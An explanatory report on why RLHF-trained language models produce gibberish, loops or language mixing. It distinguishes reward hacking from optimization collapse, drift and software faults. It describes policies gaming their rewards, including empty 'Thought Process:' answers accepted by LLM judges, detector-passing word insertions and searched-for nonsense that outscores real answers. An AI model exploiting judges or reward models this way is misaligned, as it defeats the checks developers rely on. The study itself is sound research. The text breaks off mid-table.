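# Telling degenerate RLHF text apart from ordinary reward hacking

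## What counts as degenerate text, and what can cause it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for fine-tuning a language model. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to write highly rated answers more often. The ratings originally came from a model of people's preferences, but developers now also use a second language model as a judge, or a program that checks a final answer. The model's prose usually stays readable, but sometimes a model that was fluent when training began starts to produce degenerate text: gibberish, repetition loops, or a mixture of languages that nobody asked for.

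*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of gibberish in which one model continued three unrelated stories with the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" A repetition loop looks more like "so x is 4, wait, let me check, so x is 4, wait, let me check", repeated until the answer hits its length limit. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) gives an example of language mixing, a line of mathematical reasoning in broken Thai with the Chinese characters 所式 in the middle.

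The boundary of degenerate text is unclear, especially for repetition. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, a partly trained model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and then usefully rechecks its algebra. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes an attempt to screen out loops in another reasoning model by searching for repeated runs of words, but the filter also caught legitimate checking, and the model's reasoning scores fell.

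### How training changes what a model writes

The model being trained is called the policy, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns every possible answer y a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). Developers also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model and written ρ. At the first step, π and ρ are identical.

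The training reward, r, is the score that training tries to raise. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best. They then trained a reward model, a second network that assigns each text a score, to score the labellers' pick highest. The score is a prediction of a human choice, and the network produces one for any string, including kinds of text that no labeller ever read. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a score of 8 is meaningful only relative to other scores from the same reward model.

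When a task has a checkable answer, developers can use verifiable rewards instead. For mathematics problems, DeepSeek's checker gave 1 if the final answer matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. A separate reward covered the format, and the reasoning before the answer was not scored.

At each training step, the policy samples several answers to each prompt, token by token, according to its own probabilities. A policy-gradient update then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a separate network called the value model learns to predict the reward, which provides the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. DeepSeek sampled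 16 answers per question. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Both methods also clip the update, so once the new probability of an answer or token differs from the old one by more than a set ratio, moving it further in that direction brings no more gain. Under GRPO, every token of a correct answer gets the same weight, so a stray Chinese word in the working is rewarded as much as the step that solved the problem.

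### The penalised reward and its best policy

Training on r alone gives the policy no reason to go on sounding like the reference model. Most RLHF recipes therefore subtract a KL penalty, and the optimiser works on the penalised reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The fraction π/ρ tells how many times more likely the answer has become since training began. Its natural logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat is a factor of about 2.7. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and ρ, which gives the penalty its name. For newspaper summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 and scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's own texts. An answer that had become 22,000 times more likely (10 nats) thus lost one standard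 deviation of reward.

They used the penalty to preserve variety and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because the labellers judged style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent.

The penalised reward has an exact best policy. Suppose the optimiser has found it. Moving a little probability from one answer to another can then bring no gain, and that is possible only if R has the same value for every answer to the prompt. Solving for π gives

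π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x), or π ∝ ρ · exp(r/β)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for the answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1. A smaller β gives the reward more weight relative to the reference model.

Suppose ρ gives a gibberish string a log-probability 100 nats below that of a fluent answer. Under the formula, the best policy prefers the gibberish only if its score is more than 100β higher. That is 10 points at β = 0.1, but only 0.1 points at β = 0.001. A reward-model error that is harmless in one run can therefore ruin another run with a lower β.

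Without a KL penalty, ρ no longer affects the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that this policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so a model that gives everyone the same reply may have been trained with a sound reward but no penalty.

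In practice, training departs from the formula in two ways. First, it often stops short of the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best policy's reward and found a significant gap after two million sampled continuations, which longer training largely closed. Second, developers of reasoning models often weaken or omit the penalty. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty in a long run no longer measured distance from the original model. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a report on an open-source mathematics model, notes that developers often omit the penalty to encourage long reasoning, and that the policy can then drift far from where it started.

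### Four candidate causes

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between fine-tuning failures where the target describes the wrong behaviour and those where training does not reach the target. This distinction is a good guide to the two causes people most often confuse.

In reward hacking, the optimiser works as intended but the reward is flawed, so the output earns more training reward while getting worse by the standard that the developers wanted the reward to capture. Optimization collapse happens when the updates themselves damage the policy, and the output gets worse with no gain in training reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a run on a small Gemma 4 model from Google in which accuracy fell to zero while the training loss spiked. The reward for correct formatting, one of the easiest to earn, also fell to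 zero. A rerun with the same seeds did not collapse, which makes it unlikely that the policy had found a loophole.

Reward-neutral drift is a change in the text that the training reward neither favours nor penalises. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems often led to answers mixing English, Chinese and Russian words. The answers were coherent, but users would not want them. The formula for the best policy implies that two answers with equal scores have the same relative odds as under ρ. Neutral drift should therefore appear mainly where the penalty is weak or absent, or where training is still far from its optimum.

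A software fault is an error in the training, sampling or serving code. In August 2025, a server misconfiguration at Anthropic caused Claude models to occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, as the company explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The error arose during token generation, not training.

The causes make different predictions about three quantities:

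| Cause | Training reward | True quality | Reference model's probability for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Falls, but only as far as the gain in reward covers the penalty |
| Optimization collapse | Falls or stalls | Falls | Usually falls far, with no gain in reward to cover it |
| Reward-neutral drift | Continues as before | Same on the scored task, often worse for a reader | Falls gradually, or hardly at all |
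| Software fault | Normal if the fault is in serving, unreliable if it is in the reward code | Falls, often abruptly | Very low for corrupted tokens, otherwise dependent on the fault |

The last column needs the most care. Under a working penalty, a hack has to raise the penalised reward R as well as r. If a new style of text adds 100 nats of divergence at β = 0.1 and raises r by 2 points, R drops by 8, so reward hacking is a poor explanation for it. Without a penalty, a hack only has to raise r.

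Loops break the pattern too, because the more often a model has repeated a sentence, the more likely it is to repeat it again. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) tracks this effect up to 200 repetitions in current models. The reference model may therefore give the fiftieth copy of a sentence a high probability, so a long loop can look ordinary by this measure. Corrupted tokens from a serving fault are distinctive because a correctly running copy of the policy also gives them a low probability.

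Developers usually sample answers with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This common problem, called training-inference mismatch, can occur without a bug because two correct programs can round differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares two otherwise identical runs of a 30-billion-parameter model, one with the mismatch and one without. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with the mismatch and rose to 0.753 without it. The mismatch harms the model through its updates, so it counts as optimization collapse, although the fix may be in the code.

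### Why the look of the text does not settle the cause

Language mixing can come from three of the four causes. In Magistral it was drift, as far as anyone could tell, and at Anthropic it was a serving fault. In *Progressive Code-Switching* it appears to be a hack. There, researchers trained M-Thinker with one reward from an automatic language detector and another from a stronger model that judged the reasoning. The policy reasoned largely in English and Chinese but inserted enough words of the target language to pass the detector.

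Word salad is no easier to diagnose. The GPT-2 string about things that "flowed instantly" got a nearly perfect score from its reward model. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes a case where the reward fell as the text broke down. A single token could set off the breakdown of a whole sequence when the sampling program gave it a probability above 0.4 and the training program gave it one as low as 0.01. The policy's choices also became much more random. Sampling settings can do similar damage on their own. In a late stage of training R1, DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random each choice of token is, from 1 to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text.

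Too little randomness can cause looping. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) traces research on loops back to 2018, before RLHF for language models was common, and notes that low-temperature sampling is well known to produce repetitive text. Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens before choosing, which, as *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* points out, turns a near-certain repeat into a certain one. Training can also fail to remove an existing loop. In the rStar2-Agent project, overlong answers, many of them repetitive, persisted while the developers dropped them from the training data, probably because dropping an answer gives the model no signal against it. Keeping those answers and giving them a negative reward helped.

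### What the label changes

A single project can need different repairs for different failures. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. The model also hacked the reward by sometimes leaving its reasoning section empty and giving only an answer, which the format rule allowed. The researchers added a reward for length, but some outputs then collected it with extra empty tags and no more reasoning than before, so the hack still needed a better reward. Hacks can also need different repairs from one another. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards, which developers have to rewrite, from buggy environments, which they have to fix, but notes that the line between the two is fuzzy.

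The literature uses "reward hacking" inconsistently, and many papers apply it to almost any bad result of reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists the mechanisms the term covers, from exploiting a learned reward to neglecting qualities that nobody measures. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) extends the vocabulary to distortions in the training objective that arise without an exploitable checker. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) calls the usual phrase "too coarse" and reserves it for cases where the learned reward rises while an outside judge's score falls. Under Skalse and colleagues' formal definition, summarised in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a reward is hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is truly better. A reward can be hackable in this sense without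 a particular run having exploited it.

From here on, this report uses "reward hacking" in the narrow sense, which requires a gain in the training reward. The distortions that Dong and colleagues study therefore count as optimization collapse when the reward falls with quality, while M-Thinker's Thai still counts as reward hacking. Whether a policy that settles on a single excellent answer is reward hacking depends on whether the developers wanted variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such narrowing follows from maximising expected reward, and that flawed rewards and badly tuned penalties do not fully explain it.

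## Can gibberish earn a high reward?

Gibberish has earned near-perfect scores from a sentiment classifier and passing grades from LLM judges, and a top-ranked reward model has scored it above good answers. In some cases, an ordinary training run produced the gibberish because it raised the reward. In others, researchers searched for it. A successful search proves that a high-scoring nonsense string exists, but an ordinary training run may never produce it.

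### One string for every story

The string about things that "flowed instantly" comes from a controlled test. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to study training with a reward they knew exactly, so they replaced the human labellers with a small classifier, trained on equal numbers of positive and negative Amazon product reviews to tell the two apart. GPT-2 read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens, and the classifier scored both together. The reward was the log odds of a positive review, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative". A score of 0 means even odds, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

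Without a KL penalty, the policy wrote the same words after every excerpt that the researchers printed, including one about a woman in love and another about whether someone had been on an aircraft that exploded. The mean score was about +8.0, which means a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for unpredictable output, with a target of 30 nats. That much entropy corresponds to an even choice among about ten trillion strings. The continuations varied, but every one in the paper contained "Love this ride instantly", surrounded by stray adverbs and names. The mean score was again about +8.0.

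The algebra of the KL penalty shows why the bonus did not help. The penalty term, −β log(π/ρ), splits into two parts:

−β log π(y|x) + β log ρ(y|x)

The first part of the KL penalty is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. The second part penalizes text that is improbable under the reference model. With the first part alone, the best policy is π ∝ exp(r/β). This doesn't depend on the reference model, so a fluent string and a garbled one with the same reward are equally likely. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^113 different strings of 24 tokens. Almost all of them are nonsense, so an entropy bonus alone just makes the nonsense more varied.

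The classifier's training explains how it could score such text so highly. It only ever had to sort reviews into positive and negative. It never had to decide whether a text was a review, or even whether it was English. By Bayes' rule, when the two groups are equally large, a perfect classifier's log odds for a text y are

log( p(y | positive) / p(y | negative) )

A garbled sentence is equally rare among positive and negative reviews, so its rarity cancels out of the ratio of the two probabilities. The ratio then depends on words that are more common in praise than in complaints, probably including "love", "easily" and "instantly". A word salad can use all of its 24 tokens for praise, while a real story needs most of them for neutral words. A real network is also an imperfect classifier, and it has to extrapolate on text unlike any review.

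Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherent text without the KL penalty. With the penalty, training against the same classifier produced readable but gushing lines such as "He was a real hero to the people in town."

*Manifold Percolation* (2025) describes a similar failure in a newer model, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), trained with PPO on film reviews with a sentiment reward. The policy did well at first, then suddenly began repeating text like "Good good good". A second run added a term that kept the meaning of the text close to the starting model's. Its output stayed coherent but earned a lower raw reward.

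### Summaries that kept the gist

A reward model trained on human judgments can go wrong in the same way. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reward model but KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. With light optimisation, the labellers liked the summaries more. With heavier optimisation, their preference dropped below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with it.

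The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its other summaries followed the same template: somebody is stubborn, a compromise has failed, the consequences are bad, and the writer begs for help. Each one still conveyed the rough gist of its post. The labellers had judged how faithfully a summary conveyed the post, so a single fixed string would probably have scored badly. The sentiment classifier did not score faithfulness to the excerpt, which would explain why GPT-2 could ignore the excerpt entirely.

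The researchers also tested their reward models on deliberately poor summaries. They added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the question makes no sense. The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time, and the larger one, with 6.7 billion, did so about a quarter of the time. The larger model did worse on another test, scoring a post's title printed twice above the same title printed once in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model. The heavily optimised policy was trained against an earlier reward model, so these tests are only weak evidence about where its pleas for help came from.

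### A collapse that turned out to be a hack

LLM judges can be fooled with much less text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run seemed to collapse (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions with known answers. A larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acted as the judge. It read the question, the policy's response and the reference answer, then replied YES for a reward of 1 or NO for a reward of 0.

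Those two curves look like optimization collapse. The researchers then gave the finished policy 5,000 separate questions. About 94% of its responses contained only the words "Thought Process:", and another 3% read "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct.

This is a clear example of a collapse that turned out to be reward hacking. The policy had learned a response that passed nine times in ten, whatever the question. A policy that tried to solve the problems would have needed to get nine out of ten right to do as well. Only the high reward revealed the hacking, because the length, the divergence and the text itself all suggested a broken model.

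The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. Suppose one in every hundred million of the starting model's responses is just "Thought Process:". A policy that always gives that response has a KL divergence of about 18 nats from the starting model. At the run's β of 0.01, the penalty is 0.18, while a YES earns a reward of 1 (ignoring the researchers' reward rescaling).

Very short output does not always mean that a policy has found a trick that earns high reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose outputs shrank to four tokens while it was being trained to fix software bugs, because almost none of its attempts earned any reward.

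### How often judges accept an empty answer

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten responses that contain no answer, so every YES is a false positive. One response was a blank space, three were punctuation marks, and the other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two covering general subjects. The standard prompt included an instruction to reply NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

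| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst single combination of response and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
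| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The specialised judges are models that other teams had fine-tuned to check answers. Two more judges, which Zhao and colleagues retrained, averaged below 1%. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates do not carry over to the models developers use as judges now.

A judge that rarely accepts bad answers on average can still have a serious weakness. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87% of the problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, but accepted "Solution" for only 0.1% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space for about 58% of the problems in the MATH benchmark and for none in one of the general benchmarks. A policy trained against either judge needs only one response that the judge accepts, so testing with a handful of bad answers can miss the one that training will find.

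### Why a judge would say yes to nothing

Larger judges did not consistently produce fewer false positives. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) accepted the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's hardly more often than chance. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with fairly few false positives. The false positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

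Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself, compare its solution with the reference answer, and reply YES when the two match, without really checking the response. They had occasionally seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this. If they are right, hiding the question should help, because the judge then has nothing to solve. Doing so cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH.

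Other results fit less well. On NaturalReasoning, one of the two general benchmarks, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% when the question was hidden. LLaMA3-70B accepted empty responses to about 89% of the AIME problems, many of which were surely too hard for it to solve. Some judges may tend to answer YES when little contradicts the reference answer.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably lower the judge's false-positive rate. On GSM8K, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 12.8% to 87.6%, as one might expect if reasoning encourages a judge to solve the problem itself. On a general benchmark, it cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 51.4% to 5.3%.

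*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to write stories. One version was trained directly on a self-verification signal, with the model's own assessments as the reward, and it inserted stray non-English tokens into its stories. One otherwise ordinary opening about a small-town reporter breaks off mid-sentence into a run of symbols. This version also repeated phrases somewhat more than the untrained model, scoring 13.58 against 11.51 on a repetition measure. The paper classifies the insertions as reward hacking, which may well be right. Removing the symbols and rescoring the story would test this directly. If the score does not drop, the insertions could be reward-neutral drift.

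### Nonsense that beats good answers

The strongest evidence that gibberish can earn a high reward comes from *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama version had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The researchers ran two automated searches against each model for meaningless text that scored highly, then compared the results with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts. The table gives the average scores.

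| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Nonsense from the first search | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Nonsense from the second search | +43.78 | +14.81 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |

Scores are comparable only within a column, and in both columns the nonsense scored far above the GPT-5 answers. Between 93% and 100% of the nonsense texts outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt, depending on the search and the reward model. The texts mixed repeated fragments of computer code with scraps of several languages, and no reader would mistake them for answers. The Llama-based model had ranked high on a benchmark despite this problem, presumably because such benchmarks consist mostly of ordinary text.

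The random tokens had a negative average score, and almost none of them beat a GPT-5 answer. These reward models give high scores only to particular kinds of gibberish, which are hard to produce by accident. If a policy breaks down and starts to produce nearly random tokens, a reward model like these should give it a low score. When gibberish scores well, something has probably selected it for its score.

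Zhang and colleagues designed the searches to move outside natural language and ran them without a KL penalty, so the results do not show that ordinary RLHF would also produce high-reward gibberish.

### When a KL penalty cannot rule it out

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not always prevent high reward without real improvement. If the reward's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the error grows, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. If the error is light-tailed instead, loosening the penalty still leads the best policy to real gains.

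A rough calculation shows why the tail matters. Suppose the policy raises the share of some rare kind of text in its answers from a tiny fraction q to a fraction p, and otherwise writes as before. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then about p · log(p/q). Now suppose the reference model's texts have a probability of 1/t² of being overrated by more than t points, which is a heavy tail. Texts overrated by more than a million points then make up one in 10^12. A policy that writes them in one answer out of a thousand gains about 1,000 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. With a light tail, where the probability is e^(−t), a policy that puts texts overrated by 1,000 points into one answer out of a thousand gains only one point of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 1 nat.

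The heavy-tailed policy in this example would be hard to spot, since 999 in 1,000 of its answers would look normal. It would also be hard to reach through training, because GPT-2's training used two million continuations, far too few to expect even one text with odds of one in 10^12.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of some existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that future rewards may differ. This fits Zhang and colleagues' findings, because a light tail only makes extreme errors rare, and a determined search can still find them.

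Ordinary training can also reach text that the starting model would almost never write, because it samples from the current policy rather than the reference model. If one more word of praise raises the score a little, the policy learns to write that word more often, and the next batch is sampled from the updated policy. GPT-2 probably reached its word salad this way. "Thought Process:" required a much smaller change, since it is a natural way to begin an answer and the policy only had to learn to stop there.

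## Can training produce gibberish that earns no extra reward?

Training can turn a working model into one that writes nonsense while its reward falls to zero. Papers about such runs often show only the training curves, but *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also includes the model's output.

In one experiment, researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on requests that need several calls to external tools. Partway through, the reward dropped suddenly, and the KL divergence jumped and stayed high. The model's average score on the test tasks fell from 3.5, which was already poor, to 0.

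A correct tool call in this model's format has an opening tag, a structured request, a closing tag and a marker that ends the turn. As training went on, pieces of the format appeared in ordinary sentences. One example begins "The result is", then breaks off into a tool call that contains only the end-of-turn marker. By the last stage, most outputs were just a tool-call tag and an end-of-turn marker.

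Hao and colleagues conclude that the updates had raised the probability of these control tokens too far. The model kept much of its skill. On a second benchmark, the collapsed model scored 0 when prompts used the training format, compared with 31.6 for the original model. With prompts in a different format, it scored 24.75, close to the original's 26.0. In an appendix, the researchers describe the empty outputs as a way to maximise reward or avoid penalties. The reward curve doesn't fit that description, because a policy that had found a shortcut to high reward would have kept its reward up.

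### How a few updates can wreck a policy

PPO and GRPO often take several update steps on each batch of answers, because sampling takes a lot of compute. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the answers, so the algorithm multiplies each token's weight by a probability ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the batch was sampled.

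Suppose the policy sampled a token with probability 0.01, and an update then raised that probability to 0.03, a ratio of 3. If the token came from a correct answer in a group where 4 of 16 were correct, its weight is +1.7, and the product is 5.1. Without a clip, this token would contribute about three times as much to the gradient as a token whose probability had not changed. With a clip at 1.2, the product stays at about 2 however far the ratio rises, so the token stops contributing to the gradient.

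The clip doesn't protect against every large ratio, though, because the algorithm uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products. If the same token came from a wrong answer, with a weight of −0.6, the unclipped product would be −1.8 and the clipped one about −0.7. The algorithm would use −1.8, so the token would push down at three times the usual strength. This is a sensible way to undo a mistaken rise, but it has no upper limit, so at a ratio of 40, one token from a wrong answer pushes as hard as 40 ordinary ones.

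Developers usually also cap the overall size of an update, but the cap shrinks every token's contribution by the same factor, so an outlier still dominates the update's direction. Because the same parameters produce every token, a bad update for one token in one context can change the model's text elsewhere.

The next batch then comes from the damaged policy, which gets fewer answers right, and GRPO's weights make this worse. When only 1 of the 16 answers is correct, its weight is +3.9 instead of +1.7, so a single lucky answer has more than twice the influence. The update makes everything in that answer more likely, including any nonsense. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) suspects this happened with stray gibberish tokens. When no answer in a group is correct, all the weights are zero, so a policy that fails every problem gets no signal that could repair it.

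Verma (2026) reports in *What Broke & Why* that the entropy of next-token choices fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps in the coding model whose outputs shrank to four tokens. Verma blames the scarce reward and the lack of a KL penalty or any other restraint. Rewarding the policy for entropy does not reliably prevent this. In a separate project with a search agent, small entropy bonuses failed to stop the narrowing, and large ones produced incoherent noise.

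A bad batch can also start the cycle. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with two rewards, one from an answer checker and one from a network that scored the reasoning. Long, repetitive answers did no visible harm while they were mostly wrong, but then the checker began to accept some of them as correct. Within five gradient steps, the model learned to repeat itself, and both reward and accuracy dropped sharply. The first of those steps resemble reward hacking because repetition was rewarded. But the policy ended up with less reward than it started with, so the run as a whole was a collapse.

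### Two programs, two probabilities

Training-inference mismatch can distort the updates even when the reward and the learning settings are sound. The sampling program is built for speed and the training program for computing gradients, so they may add the same numbers in a different order and round to slightly different totals. The number of prompts processed together can also change the order of addition.

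The sampler and the trainer give most tokens nearly the same probability. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* gives an example where the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer, given the same weights and text, ranked a colon and a line break first, with a probability of 0.56. Across a training run of a smaller model, the average gap was small, but the worst tokens in a batch differed by up to about 1 nat, a factor of 2.7 in probability. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found more extreme cases in a 32-billion-parameter model, where some tokens had a probability of 1 in the sampler and 0 in the trainer.

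These gaps matter because a basic policy-gradient update is valid only when training is on-policy, meaning that the model being updated is also the model that wrote the samples. At a single position in the text, the average update is

Σ π_sample(a) · A(a) · ∇log π_train(a) = Σ [π_sample(a) / π_train(a)] · A(a) · ∇π_train(a)

where the sum runs over the possible tokens a, A(a) is the token's weight, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the parameters. The two sides are equal because ∇log π is ∇π divided by π. When the programs agree, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the update raises the expected reward. When they disagree, training is off-policy, even if both programs hold identical weights. A token with a probability of 0.4 in the sampler and 0.01 in the trainer, as in LongCat-Next's worst cases, counts 40 times as much as it should.

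The standard remedy is importance sampling, which cancels the fraction by multiplying each token's term by π_train/π_sample. That ratio is 0.025 in this example. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would be 40, and a single token could again dominate the update. Yao and colleagues therefore cap the ratio, a method called truncated importance sampling.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance ran into the problem while training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason with tools. Four GRPO runs learned steadily at first, then their gradients exploded and the model collapsed. The usual fixes didn't help. Some of the failed runs took only one update per batch, so reusing old samples could not have been the whole cause, and the researchers began to suspect the gap between the two programs.

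The strongest evidence comes from a controlled comparison of GRPO runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*. With a sampler built to match the trainer bit for bit, the training reward held at about 0.93. With an ordinary sampler, and with the trainer recomputing the old probabilities itself, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and was close to zero after about step 1,665.

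The reward still dropped to about 0.4 with a natural fix, which is to use the sampler's own recorded probabilities in the ratio. The gradient still follows the trainer's arithmetic, so an improvement there may not carry over to the sampler that writes the answers. In the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to the one their weights called for, compared with none when the matched sampler was used. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that training should aim to improve the policy as the sampling program runs it.

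The matched-sampler paper includes no text from its collapsed runs. A reward near zero could mean gibberish or fluent but wrong answers, so it is good evidence of collapse but only indirect evidence of degenerate text.

### A false signal in the objective

Rounding errors ought to stay about the same size throughout training, but in some runs the mismatch keeps growing. Dong and colleagues set out to explain this. They start by comparing the objective that the developers intended, J, with the one that the optimiser actually works on, J′. Write X for a token's term in the objective (its weight times its ratio, scaled by the length of the answer) and m for π_sample/π_train. To a first approximation, and ignoring clipping,

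J′ ≈ J + Σ Cov(X, m)

The covariance measures whether tokens with a high X also tend to have a high m. Since m averages exactly 1 under the trainer's probabilities, the mismatch matters here only if m is correlated with X.

Suppose two tokens are possible at some position. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, while the sampler gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The first token has a term of +1 and the second a term of −1. The terms average 0 under the trainer's probabilities but 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 under the sampler's. The extra 0.2 is the covariance, and it appears even though no answer has improved.

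An update can therefore raise the objective by making good answers more likely, as intended, or by widening the gap between the programs where that raises the objective. Dong and colleagues call the second objective-level hacking.

They tested the idea on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The two programs can send the same token through different sub-networks, which leaves more room for mismatch. Each training step used 128 mathematics problems with 16 answers apiece, followed by four updates with no KL penalty. The researchers measured mismatch as the spread of π_train/π_sample across all tokens in a step.

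The first experiment added truncated importance sampling, which changes how much each token counts in the objective but not the arithmetic in either program. If rounding were the only cause, the mismatch should have grown as before, but it grew much more slowly and the validation scores improved. It still grew somewhat, which suggested another source.

That source appears to have been clipping, which is supposed to keep training stable. Dong and colleagues compared upper limits of 1.2, 1.24 and 1.28 on the ratio for each token. The mismatch grew faster under tighter limits, although even the tightest clipped only about 3.5 tokens in a thousand by step 400. Clipping removes a token from the update, which changes how much the remaining tokens count, and it removes some kinds of token more often than others. A related algorithm that clips a single ratio for the whole answer showed no abnormal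 growth in the mismatch.

A comparison between algorithms can't establish the cause, because the algorithms differ in several ways. The researchers therefore took the stable version and distorted its token weights on purpose:

| Change to the stable version | Abnormal growth in mismatch? |
|---|---|
| Tokens with a probability below 0.1 count 1.2, 2 or 3 times as much | Yes, and faster with a larger multiple |
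| Tokens with a probability below 0.1 count for nothing | Yes |
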